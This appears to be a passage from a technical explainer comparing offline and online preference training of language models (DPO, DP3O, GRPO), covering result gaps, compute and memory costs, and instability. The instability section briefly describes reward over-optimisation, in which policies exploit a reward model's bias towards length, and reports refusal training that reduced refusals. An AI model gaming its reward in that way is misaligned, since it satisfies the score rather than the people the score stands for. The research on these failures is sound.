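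Soft labels also change how strongly each pair affects the policy. In the first update, DPO gives both the close pair and the clear pair a weight of 0.5, while DP3O gives them 0.1 and 0.45. If the preference model disagrees with a label and q is 0.3, the policy moves slightly against the label. This can correct a mistaken label, but it can also introduce an error if the preference model is wrong.

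### How much of the gap it closes

Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested several combinations of labels and responses on the larger Pythia model. The golden reward model compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model and with the preferred responses in the dataset. Each score is the average of the two win rates, in per cent.

| Source of the labels | Fixed responses | Fresh responses over three rounds |
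|---|---:|---:|
| No separate preference model | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Explicit model, choosing a winner | – | 72.7 |
| Explicit model, giving probabilities | 68.0 | 74.3 |

The first row shows ordinary DPO and a version in which the policy's implicit rewards label its own new responses. DP3O, at 68.0 per cent, closed half of the 9.4-point gap between ordinary DPO and standard iterative DPO, and took less time to train. Zhang, Zhou and Cai call its performance comparable to that of iterative DPO, but this is true mainly against the starting model, where DP3O's win rate was 82.7 per cent and iterative DPO's was 84.3 per cent. Against the dataset's preferred responses, the rates were 53.2 and 61.1 per cent.

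With soft labels from the explicit model, fresh responses also added 6.3 points, more than the 4.7 points that soft labels added to fixed data. The results therefore show that the preference model matters a lot, but not that it matters more than fresh data.

Two methods that soften every label by the same amount scored 54.7 and 58.3 per cent, below ordinary DPO, so the benefit didn't come from making the labels less certain in general. Soft labels from an implicit model also worked worse than those from an explicit one.

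The preference model mattered even more when the labels were unreliable. With 30 per cent of the labels reversed, ordinary DPO scored 49.1 per cent, DP3O 59.6 and iterative DPO 54.4. With 45 per cent reversed, DP3O still scored 39.9 per cent, but iterative DPO fell to 11.3 per cent and won only 17 per cent of comparisons with its starting model. New responses made the policy worse because a poor preference model ranked them.

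The golden reward model and the explicit preference model both followed the Bradley-Terry rule, which probably made the true preferences easier to learn. In another test, a language-model judge supplied the true preferences instead. The explicit model still predicted them 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 68.3 per cent for a small model trained as a judge and 52.2 per cent for one that was only prompted.

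Gains on ordinary chat benchmarks were smaller. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, DP3O scored 17.6 per cent with Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1 per cent for DPO, and 19.3 per cent with Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2 per cent for DPO. The DPO scores came from an earlier paper by other researchers, so small differences in training or evaluation could account for part of the gain.

### Where coverage still matters

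Liu and colleagues consider the distinction between online and offline data incidental to human utility, whereas according to the coverage account, offline training is weak because its data lack evidence about good responses. In Humanline's chat results, the same pairs produced a much better policy with a different loss, so a weak result from an ordinary offline run does not prove that coverage was poor.

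Humanline also fits poorly with Song and colleagues' emphasis on controlling drift. It improves results while repeatedly moving the reference model, which loosens the tie to the starting model. It may help by letting the policy move further in a useful direction. Unlike Tang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues compared win rates without matching the policies for KL divergence, so their results can't show whether this explains the improvement.

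However, Humanline and the coverage account make similar predictions about improbable data. Changing the loss can make better use of responses that are already likely under the policy, but it can't supply evidence about good responses that the dataset lacks. Humanline's clipping may also discard much of the training signal from unlikely responses. A low average log-probability is therefore a useful warning sign, although a dataset made up entirely of likely responses may still contain no excellent ones.

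DP3O has a similar limit. Its preference model can evaluate new responses, but the offline method uses it only on stored ones. If every stored goldfish poem is mediocre, soft labels only show more accurately which mediocre poem is better. An iterative method can apply the same preference model to the better poems the policy starts to write, which may be why fresh responses added more when the labels were better.

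The difference between explicit and implicit judges can't explain some of the gaps between online and offline training. In Humanline's chat experiments, the same reward model labelled both datasets, yet ordinary offline training still did worse. Nor can it explain the gaps in Kim and colleagues' summarisation test or Tang and colleagues' experiment with shuffled pairs, because a separate model supplied the labels throughout. These experiments used hard labels, so soft labels might have narrowed the gaps.

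The two accounts are compatible when the starting model already writes good responses fairly often. Zhao and colleagues describe online preference optimisation as mainly reshaping what a model can already produce, and a fixed dataset from such a model may contain enough examples to do the same. In that case, a better loss or more accurate labels could help more than new samples. As the policy improves beyond its stored examples, fresh responses become more useful, if the preference model still ranks them accurately.

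## What each approach costs

Whether fresh responses are worth generating depends on the resources they require. A training run uses computing time to write responses, score them and update the policy's weights, and it occupies memory throughout. People also have to supply the judgements behind the scores. Offline and online training need nearly all the same resources, but at different times.

| Cost | Offline | Semi-online | Online |
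|---|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | Once, before training | At every refresh | At every step |
| Scoring responses | Once, before training | At every refresh | At every step |
| Gradient steps | At every step | At every step | At every step |
| Memory during training | Policy and reference model | Also a generator and usually a scorer | Also a generator and usually a scorer |
| Human labelling | Once | Once, unless the developer renews the reward model's data | Once, unless the developer renews the reward model's data |

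A semi-online run often generates as many responses as an online one, but the developer spends less time waiting because the generator produces responses for many steps at once. With s = 100, it produces 100 steps' worth at a time.

### Writing the responses

*Humanline* provides the clearest measurement. Liu and colleagues timed GRPO on Llama3-8B-Instruct with four Nvidia H100 GPUs and repeated each run five times. Online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO on about the same number of training examples. The Humanline version took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO because it copied the policy's weights into the reference model at every step. Copying them every four steps gave equally good chat results, so a developer could probably avoid much of the extra time.

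The online run took twelve times as long as the offline run. Most of the extra time presumably went on generating and scoring responses, although the system also saves and reloads the policy between rounds. The policy generated eight responses to each of 12,288 prompts, about 98,000 in all, and was trained on at most the best and the worst for each prompt. Only about 20,000 responses, or one in five, contributed to a gradient step. Sampling at every step, instead of every 32, was slower still.

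In maths, a policy also spends time on problems that are too easy or too hard for it. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half the problems in each batch, and could identify them only after generating the solutions. Increasing the group size beyond eight solutions per problem didn't improve GRPO further.

The twelvefold difference doesn't include making the offline dataset. Its creators had already sampled responses and scored them with the same reward model that the online runs used. A developer who had to do this first would do much of the generation that online training requires, so only a developer who already has suitable data gets the full saving.

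The difference is smaller when the developer refreshes the data only a few times. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, training took 0.92 hours with ordinary DPO, 1.55 hours with DP3O and 2.67 hours with three rounds of iterative DPO. DP3O took 42 per cent less time than iterative DPO, but closed only half of the quality gap between ordinary and iterative DPO. Stopping iterative DPO after two rounds would not have been worthwhile, because its average win rate was still slightly below ordinary DPO's.

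DP3O takes 0.63 hours longer than ordinary DPO, mainly because the developer has to train a preference model and score the stored pairs with it. The developer needs to do this only once, so a second run with a different β should take little longer than ordinary DPO.

### Running generation and training side by side

The simplest online system alternates between generating a batch of responses with the current policy and training on that batch. An asynchronous system does both at once, on separate GPUs. This saves the most time when the two jobs take equally long. If generation and training each take six minutes, running them together cuts the time per batch from twelve minutes to six. If generation takes eleven minutes and training takes one, the time falls only from twelve minutes to eleven, or 8 per cent. To save more, the developer has to move GPUs from training to generation until both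 jobs take about the same time.

Liu and colleagues measured their twelvefold difference without overlapping generation and training. A well-balanced asynchronous system would narrow the difference in elapsed time, but much less in GPU-hours, because the GPUs still have to generate the same responses. In 2024, *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* reported training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about 40 per cent faster than a synchronous run, with the same final performance.

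Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 for generation, or 16 for generation when they trained on maths and chat together. The split in GPUs may not match the split in computing time, because either group may have spent part of the run waiting for the other. They don't report how much time they saved by refreshing the generation model less often. The benefit should be greatest for large models and for agents whose attempts take a long time.

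If the intervals are as long as those in Tian and colleagues' maths runs, which lasted up to thousands of steps, a developer could generate the responses on different machines at a time of day when computing is cheaper.

### What has to fit in memory

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Training it in a common set-up takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, because the system also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages.

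Offline DPO needs that training copy and a frozen reference model, for a total of about 144 gigabytes. If the developer saves the reference model's probabilities in advance, the total falls back to 128 gigabytes. Online training with a generator and an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs about 176 gigabytes. Replacing the reward model with a 70-billion-parameter judge raises this to about 300 gigabytes, and the judge alone does not fit on one 80-gigabyte H100. These totals exclude the working memory for the responses, which can be large. Liu and colleagues had to use a much smaller model for maths than for chat because the solutions were so long.

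With Humanline, the developer can't save the reference model's probabilities in advance, because that model keeps changing. Liu and colleagues used the same reference model for GRPO's KL penalty so that they wouldn't need a third copy of the model.

Lanchantin and colleagues argue that online DPO needs less memory than GRPO because each training step uses two responses per prompt instead of a whole group. They are right, but GRPO can partly close this gap by processing the group a few responses at a time, though this takes longer. It can do so because it computes every response's advantage before it updates the policy.

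### Ranking jokes can cost more than training on them

Judging the responses in a fixed dataset for a subjective task may take a lot of compute before training begins. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had two large models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, mostly news headlines. Llama 3.3 70B then ranked the jokes for each prompt by comparing every pair, which took about 132 node-hours. A node is a machine that typically holds several H100 GPUs.

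Training was quick by comparison. Ajayi and Mitra used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model frozen. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO took 18.5 minutes and an offline variant of GRPO 23.7. Their slowest run, which trained on written-out reasoning as well as jokes, took six hours. They ruled out standard GRPO because putting this kind of judging inside the training loop would have cost too much.

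A full tournament of 24 jokes needs 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 comparisons, so tournaments for 1,200 prompts need 331,200. These take 132 node-hours, or about 1.4 seconds per comparison. An online run that made five passes through the prompts, with new tournaments on each pass, would need 1.66 million comparisons, or about 660 node-hours.

Online training doesn't have to use a tournament, though. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a story-writing model with a method that needs fewer comparisons. For each prompt, they picked one of the policy's stories at random and compared all the others with it. Each story received a reward of +1 if it beat the random one and −1 if it lost. A group of 24 stories needs only 23 comparisons.

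A developer who needs only the best and worst of 24 jokes for a DPO pair can find them in 34 comparisons, provided the judge is consistent. The judge compares the jokes in 12 pairs, then finds the best of the 12 winners in 11 comparisons and the worst of the 12 losers in another 11. Online DPO can also work with two jokes and one comparison. The hours below are based on the speed of Ajayi and Mitra's judge.

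| How the judge compares the jokes | Comparisons per prompt | One pass through 1,200 prompts | Five online passes | Node-hours for five passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every joke with every other | 276 | 331,200 | 1,656,000 | 660 |
| To find the best and worst | 34 | 40,800 | 204,000 | 81 |
| Every joke with one random joke | 23 | 27,600 | 138,000 | 55 |
| Two jokes only | 1 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 2.4 |

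Five online passes, with each joke judged against a random reference joke, would need less than half the judging time of the single tournament used to build the fixed dataset. With two jokes per prompt, five passes would produce 6,000 pairs, the same number Ajayi and Mitra used for DPO, in about 2 per cent of the tournament's judging time. A developer could therefore train on fresh jokes without running the full tournament, which made judging during training look impractical.

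The methods that use fewer comparisons give a noisier signal. In the tournament, each joke's rating is based on 23 comparisons, so one odd verdict has little effect. With a random reference, each joke's reward is based on a single comparison. If the reference happens to be the best or worst joke in the group, the others all lose or all win, so they receive the same reward and GRPO gets no information about which of them is better. With a consistent judge, this happens in 8 per cent of groups of 24 and a quarter of groups of eight. Random pairs also contain many near-ties, whereas Ajayi and Mitra always paired one of the top five jokes with one of the bottom five.

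Other choices can increase the compute needed again. Judging each pair in both orders, as Guo and colleagues did, doubles every figure in the table. Li and colleagues' reward model writes an analysis of both stories before giving a verdict, so each comparison involves generating text as well as processing it. A conventional reward model needs much less compute, because 24 jokes require only 24 short calculations and no comparisons.

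Ajayi and Mitra spread the cost of their tournament over six training runs. The rankings supplied 12,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 6,000 pairs for DPO and all 28,800 jokes for the GRPO variant. Ajayi and Mitra trained each method with and without reasoning. The six runs took about seven hours in total, so ranking still accounted for most of the cost. Neither preference method improved on supervised fine-tuning, which took seven minutes.

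### Paying and waiting for people

Human labels often cost more than any of the computing. Li and colleagues had professional screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of stories. If each pair took five minutes, one person would need over 330 hours, or about eight working weeks. Because such labels are expensive, they added pairs judged by several strong language models, keeping a pair only if every model chose the same story whichever one came first. With two models, each candidate pair needed four judgements.

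Li and colleagues trained the story model online, but the screenwriters' labels were a one-off cost because the reward model scored the new responses. Training offline directly on the same 4,000 pairs would have cost just as much in labels. Online training needs a larger labelling budget only if people keep judging new responses as the policy changes.

If people label comparisons during online training, the delay may matter more than their wages. Suppose each training step needs 64 comparisons, and ten people work at once and take a minute for each. Labelling then takes 6.4 minutes per step, or about 107 hours over a thousand steps. If 40 GPUs were reserved for the run, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, more than 4,000 GPU-hours would be spent idle. With an offline dataset, people can take weeks over their judgements without leaving hardware idle. Collecting labels in a few large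 rounds is a workable compromise, because the developer can release the GPUs between rounds.

### What each pair is worth

Online training costs more per pair, but each pair may improve the policy more. In an early comparison, *LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) first trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 10,000 stored pairs. The model scored 12.7 on a version of Arena-Hard with weaker reference answers. Adding 10,000 pairs of the model's own responses raised the score to 14.6. Training on 100,000 stored pairs instead gave 14.9, a slightly higher score from five times as many pairs.

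Yu and colleagues call this online training, but they generated the new pairs in a single batch, so it is one round of iterative DPO. The two sets of pairs also had different prompts and labellers. The new pairs helped only on chat. On a group of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, they added almost nothing, while the larger stored dataset raised the average from 55.3 to 56.0.

Yu and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and kept the best and worst, so the model had to write 50,000 responses to get 10,000 pairs. Humanline's timings, one hour to train on 20,000 responses and eleven to generate and score 98,000, allow a rough estimate of the computing each route took. The new pairs would take about 5.6 hours to produce and one hour to train on, while training on the other 90,000 stored pairs would take nine hours. The models, hardware and scorers were different, so the real figures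 could easily favour either route. Stored pairs don't have to be generated, but training on them still takes computing time, and a developer who needs ten times as many may save none.

Extra passes over the same preference pairs cannot replace additional pairs. Yu and colleagues found that training for more steps on a fixed dataset soon stopped improving results, and that larger datasets delayed this plateau. Training on 100,000 pairs also gave better results than training on 10,000 pairs selected by any of five filtering methods.

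However, tuning takes less compute with a stored dataset. Yu and colleagues found that the best value of β stayed about the same as they added data, so they could search for it with 10,000 pairs and then train once on the full set. A developer training online has to generate new responses for each value of β, because each value produces a different policy.

Stored data becomes less useful when the developer switches to another model. Responses written by Llama3-8B-Instruct were useful for training that model but did little for Gemma2-27B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary offline DPO on these responses raised the Gemma model's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 45.9 to only 48.6 per cent and lowered its uncorrected rate. Responses from a smaller Gemma model worked much better.

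A developer who replaces old responses can still reuse the prompts, and can also reuse the reward model if it still judges the new model's responses accurately. Before collecting new responses, the developer can check the average probability that the new model gives the stored ones, since a low average is a warning sign of poor results. This check takes one pass over the text and requires no generation.

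### The cheaper route to equal quality

The number of planned runs often settles the matter. Let P be the cost of producing a fixed dataset, T the cost of one training run on it and O the cost of one online run. If both routes give equally good policies, the fixed dataset is cheaper over n runs when

P + nT < nO, or n > P / (O − T)

In Humanline's GRPO results, offline and online training reach nearly equal quality after the length correction. Measured in units of one ordinary offline run, its timings give 2 for a run on a fixed dataset (T) and 12 for an online run (O). If producing the dataset takes about as long as generating and scoring responses online, that adds 11 units (P). One run then takes 13 units with a fixed dataset and 12 online, so storing the responses saves no time. Two runs take 15 units with a fixed dataset and 24 online, and five take 21 and 60. If the data already exists,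 P is zero and the fixed dataset saves time from the first run.

This calculation assumes that training on the fixed dataset can reach the required quality. For the larger Gemma model, Humanline matched online training's length-corrected win rate only with responses from a related model. In Kalisz and colleagues' protein experiments, the simpler offline method was more cost-effective with 100 scores, but only the online version gained from having more. Online training can therefore be cheaper, despite its extra computing, when each score is expensive, as with a laboratory measurement or an expert's opinion.

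Offline training will usually cost least for a modest change of tone when the developer already has a few thousand preference pairs whose responses are likely under the model. If the developer has to generate the data anyway and expects to train only once or twice, a few rounds of refreshed data with a cheap scorer are worth considering. Refreshing the data at every step is hardest to justify on cost, since less frequent refreshes usually worked about as well.

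## How each approach becomes unstable

Offline training can also become unstable, although developers often choose it because they expect it to be more stable than online training. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* calls online training "notoriously unstable" and recommends fixed data partly for that reason, but in the same paper an ordinary offline run on maths lost accuracy abruptly after about 14,000 steps.

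Online and offline training tend to fail differently. An online policy is trained on its own outputs, so a small fault can grow. If slightly shorter answers win in one batch, the answers in the next batch are even shorter. Offline training avoids this loop because its data is fixed, but that also means the data can't correct new habits the policy develops during training.

### Sudden divergence

Lanchantin and colleagues report that their DPO runs often diverged without warning. They suspect Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. For each weight, Adam computes

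step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays at 10⁻⁷ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the step is 91 per cent of the learning rate, almost as large as for a gradient 10,000 times bigger. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the step shrinks to 0.1 per cent of the learning rate, while a gradient of 10⁻³ still produces a step of 91 per cent. A larger ε therefore stops the optimiser from amplifying noise when there is little left to learn.

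Raising ε made the runs more stable but slower. A higher learning rate or a looser cap on gradient size can offset the slowdown. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the instability as a problem with DPO in general, so it is not a specific drawback of online training.

Their chat runs were too unstable with data refreshed every 100 steps, although the same interval worked well in maths. But the chat runs used a much smaller ε (10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴), a smaller β (0.01 instead of 0.1) and a frozen reference model. Any of these could have caused the instability, so the result doesn't show that chat needs fresher data than maths.

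Updating the reference model can prevent a collapse or cause one. Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO on maths was stable when they updated the reference at every step, and at greater risk of collapse when they froze it. In *Humanline*'s maths experiment, updating at every step caused a collapse. That experiment used the GRPO loss, a smaller model and responses up to 64 steps old, so an update interval that is safe in one system may not be safe in another. Humanline also required a new learning rate or gradient cap, between 0.1 and 4 times the old value.

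### Answers that shrink, grow or become alike

At the start of Lanchantin and colleagues' maths training, the model's shorter solutions were more likely to be correct than its longer ones. Online DPO with a frozen reference model exaggerated this pattern until the solutions became extremely short, and the validation reward fell as they shortened. Faster training made this more likely. In stable runs, the solutions gradually grew longer.

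In chat, the responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer ones higher scores. This is a form of over-optimisation in which the score keeps rising but part of the gain reflects length instead of quality. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, which helps to avoid the worst versions of the policy but doesn't remove the incentive for length during training. A length penalty or a reward model less biased towards length would address the cause.

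Online training is more exposed to reward over-optimisation because the policy can find new responses that the reward model overrates. Fixed data offers only partial protection. If the stored labels favour long answers, an offline policy learns that bias too. Tang and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall in both online and offline training.

The policy's responses can also become less varied. Researchers measure this with entropy, the average of −log p over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.17. Low entropy is a particular problem for GRPO, because a group of near-identical responses with equal scores gives the policy nothing to learn from.

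Lanchantin and colleagues found that entropy fell substantially in all their online and semi-online maths runs, even where response length stayed steady. It fell less in chat, perhaps because a reward model gives graded scores instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Rewarding entropy didn't reliably keep it stable. They saw no fall in the offline run, but they measured entropy there on text from the frozen starting model, so they could have missed one.

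### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Online systems usually run the policy in two programs, a fast one that generates responses and another that computes gradients. Even with identical weights, the programs can give the same token different probabilities, because they round and add numbers in a different order. On a computer that kept only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first would give 101. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, responses that seem on-policy are therefore slightly off-policy for the program that trains on them.

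*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether this mismatch matters. It compares vLLM, a widely used generator, with a generator built to reproduce the training program's probabilities exactly. Both runs trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths, using a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the exact generator, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. The runs differed only in the generator, so the mismatch alone was enough to cause the collapse.

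The average difference between the programs was small, but in a 1.7-billion-parameter model their log-probabilities for some tokens differed by nearly 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. GRPO runs with this model failed too. When the training program recalculated the probabilities of the sampled tokens, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered and later dropped almost to zero. Using the generator's own probabilities avoided the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. With the exact generator, the reward stayed near 0.93.

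The usual safeguard, monitoring KL divergence between successive policies, was no use as an early warning. In the run with recalculated probabilities, the KL estimates stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, even though the updates were biased, especially for tokens in below-average responses.

Exact generation removes the cause but is somewhat slower. A faster correction reweights each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, caps that weight, and discards whole responses for which the programs' probabilities differ too much. In the tests, all on maths, this correction performed almost as well as exact generation.

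Researchers disagree about how much of the failures rounding explains. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch between training and inference grows along with gradient noise as the model changes, and uses a surge in response length as the signal to adjust the learning rate. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the mismatch into a numerical part that stays roughly constant and a part that changes during training, which is compatible with both explanations. Offline training avoids this problem because it generates no responses.

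### The loss falls and so does the preferred response

DPO can make a preferred response less likely even as its loss falls, so the loss can't be used to detect this failure. Suppose a preferred and a rejected poem both have a log-probability of −20 under the policy and the reference model. Training lowers the policy's log-probability to −25 for the preferred poem and −40 for the rejected one. Their log-ratios are then −5 and −20, a gap of 15. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from −log σ(0) = 0.69 to −log σ(1.5) = 0.20.

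Training has gone well by this measure, but the preferred poem is about 150 times less likely than before. The loss does not show which responses have become more likely instead.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They studied its simplest form by training models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 per cent to a low of 1 per cent, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" also lost almost all its probability, but to harmless variants such as "yes".

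To choose the next token, a model represents the text so far as a vector, a list of numbers, and scores each possible token by how well the token's own vector lines up with it. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction from "Never"'s vector to "No"'s.

Suppose, for example, that the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels the negative meaning they share and leaves (0, 1). Moving one unit in this direction does not change the score of "No", but it lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the three words start with probabilities of 85, 5 and 10 per cent, moving three units changes these to about 30, 0.1 and 70 per cent. The model now ranks "No" far above "Never", as it was trained to do, but it usually answers "Yes".

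For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the vectors along the preferred and rejected responses, and a higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. In tests on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the probability of preferred responses always fell more in the groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The amount of wording that differed between the two responses was almost no help in predicting these changes.

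### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Displacement is often harmless in ordinary chat training, where an equally good answer can replace the preferred one. Razin and colleagues found a harmful case when they used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge model labelled refusals as better than compliance.

Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B already refused most requests, so for over 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B. The rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. The models were trained only for refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

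The data was on-policy and offline, the combination that earlier sections recommended for good coverage. Two responses sampled from the same model are both likely under that model, but they can be nearly identical. Developers who generate their own pairs therefore need to check that the two responses differ in the quality being trained.

Razin and colleagues compared three repairs. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals further. Refusals fell again when they kept more than about 15 per cent, so this repair requires discarding most of the dataset. Training on more distinct responses from a variety of models, labelled by people, also prevented the fall.

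Other experiments suggest that displacement rarely reverses by itself. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 per cent of the preferred responses that lost probability in DPO's first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss, which pulls a preferred response's probability back towards its reference value once it falls, cut this to 4.21 per cent. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), dialogue training made both the preferred and rejected responses less likely and shifted probability towards outputs that a small Pythia model already rated as highly probable.

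Maths is especially vulnerable because correct and incorrect solutions share many steps. Making an incorrect solution less likely also makes the shared steps less likely, which lowers the probability of the correct solution. In *Future Policy Approximation*, both kinds of solution became less likely throughout the offline run that later lost accuracy. Adding a KL penalty raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 46.3 to 48.4, and a method that reduces the weight of incorrect solutions before they become too unlikely raised it to 51.8. The conflict between good and bad responses was much weaker in dialogue and film reviews, so the maths results may overstate the risk for subjective tasks.

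Fresh data reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online maths runs, preferred responses lost little probability, and adding a supervised term didn't help. But *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that GRPO often left correct answers less likely or barely more likely than before. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that, in models that use search tools, correct responses kept losing probability until the gradients grew and training collapsed.

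### An equaliser that stops receiving settings

In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (September 2026), Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues compare the two approaches on a task where the reward depends on taste but a program can check the format. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker settings. The model has to output two numbers between −6 and 6, in a form such as [1.5, −3.2].

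The researchers had about 90,000 judgements from listeners on whether a setting satisfied a request. For each request, they estimated the probability that listeners would accept each possible setting and used that probability as the reward. Online GRPO could look up the reward of any new setting, and an output in the wrong format scored −1, the lowest possible reward. For offline DPO, they used the same rewards to build preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of outputs in the correct format on unfamiliar requests.

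| β | GRPO, 0.5B model | GRPO, 1.5B model | DPO, 0.5B model | DPO, 1.5B model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 69 |
| 1.0 | 94 | 100 | 98 | 10 |

Stylianou and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of malformed outputs in the DPO dataset. For example, if the policy starts adding a sentence before the numbers, the dataset has no pair that trains it not to.

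The gap is large, but the row for β = 0 is weak evidence of collapse. In the DPO formula, β multiplies the difference between the log-ratios, so at zero the loss is constant and training shouldn't change the model. β has a different role in GRPO, where setting it to zero removes only the KL penalty and the policy still learns from the reward.

In some runs, DPO may also have failed to teach the format, rather than destroying it. The untuned 1.5B model produced valid settings every time, but with a detailed prompt that the trained models didn't receive. This could help explain why the larger model produced valid settings only 10 per cent of the time at β = 1.0, where DPO keeps the policy closest to its starting point.

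Online training also did worse at some settings. With β = 0.5, the smaller model's format rate was 81 per cent with two samples per request, 100 per cent with eight or 16, and 96 per cent with 32. Running DPO after GRPO produced the best model, but its effect was erratic. For the larger model, adding DPO raised the reward from 0.52 to 0.60 when GRPO had used 16 samples, and lowered it from 0.51 to 0.40 when GRPO had used eight. The best configuration averaged 0.58 over four repeated runs, so the variation came mainly from the settings.

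### Code models that improve and then collapse

In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (September 2026), Anand, Pachika and colleagues trained six code models entirely offline. They used 8,321 Python programs that people had submitted for 609 programming problems, with a record of whether each program worked. A program that passed every test earned a reward of 1, and failures earned between −0.1 and −1. Each model trained on the same programs for ten passes (epochs). The scores are the percentage of simple Python problems that each model solved at the first attempt.

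| Model | Before training | Best score | Epoch of best score | After ten epochs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 54 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 64 | 79 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56 | 57 | 5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3 | 34 | 4 | 11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

DeepSeek 1.3B, the only model that stayed stable, had the lowest learning rate and learned almost nothing. Qwen 0.5B shows the same trade-off between stability and learning. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, it never solved a problem. At 10⁻⁵, it climbed slowly to 33 per cent and finished at 23 per cent. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it reached 44 per cent after two epochs but fell to 4 per cent by the fourth.

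Anand and colleagues found that the variance of the log-probabilities the models gave to tokens in the stored programs stayed below 0.12 in stable runs with low learning rates but exceeded 3,000 in two runs that collapsed. They ruled out a change in how much the advantages varied, which is a common cause of instability in online training. That variation stayed constant because every group of four programs contained one that worked and one that failed badly.

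They also measured how far each stored token scored below the model's highest-scoring token. This gap began near zero, so the programs were initially close to what the models were likely to write. It then grew for both correct and incorrect programs, usually faster for the incorrect ones. Performance improved when the gap grew moderately but collapsed when it grew large.

These measurements are good warning signs, but they don't prove what caused the collapse. The loss is a likely contributor. For a failed program, it keeps falling as the program's probability approaches zero, so repeated training has no natural stopping point. DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between its responses widens, and Anand and colleagues' loss lacks the clipping and KL penalty common in online training. The experiment shows that offline training can collapse badly, but a model with a more constrained loss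 might have trained for longer on the same data without collapsing.

New data helped even though it didn't come from the policy. Anand and colleagues took a Qwen 0.5B checkpoint that scored 42 per cent and continued training it on different human-written programs for the same problems. The gap returned to nearly zero and the score rose to 46 per cent.

### Spotting a failure and repairing it

| Failure | Where researchers saw it | Warning sign | What helped |
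|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden divergence | DPO | Sharp change in the loss or gradients | Larger Adam ε |
| Length drift | Online and semi-online | Average response length | Reference updates in maths, length-adjusted checkpoints in chat |
| Loss of entropy | Online and semi-online maths | Entropy of new responses | No reliable repair in Meta's tests |
| Software mismatch | Online | Different probabilities for the same tokens | Exact generation or reweighting |
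| Preferred responses become less likely | Mostly offline | Their log-probability, tracked separately from the loss | More distinct pairs or a supervised term |
| Invalid format | Mostly offline DPO | Share of outputs that a program can read | An online penalty |
| Collapse after repeated passes | Offline code training | Test scores after each pass | Stopping early or changing the data |

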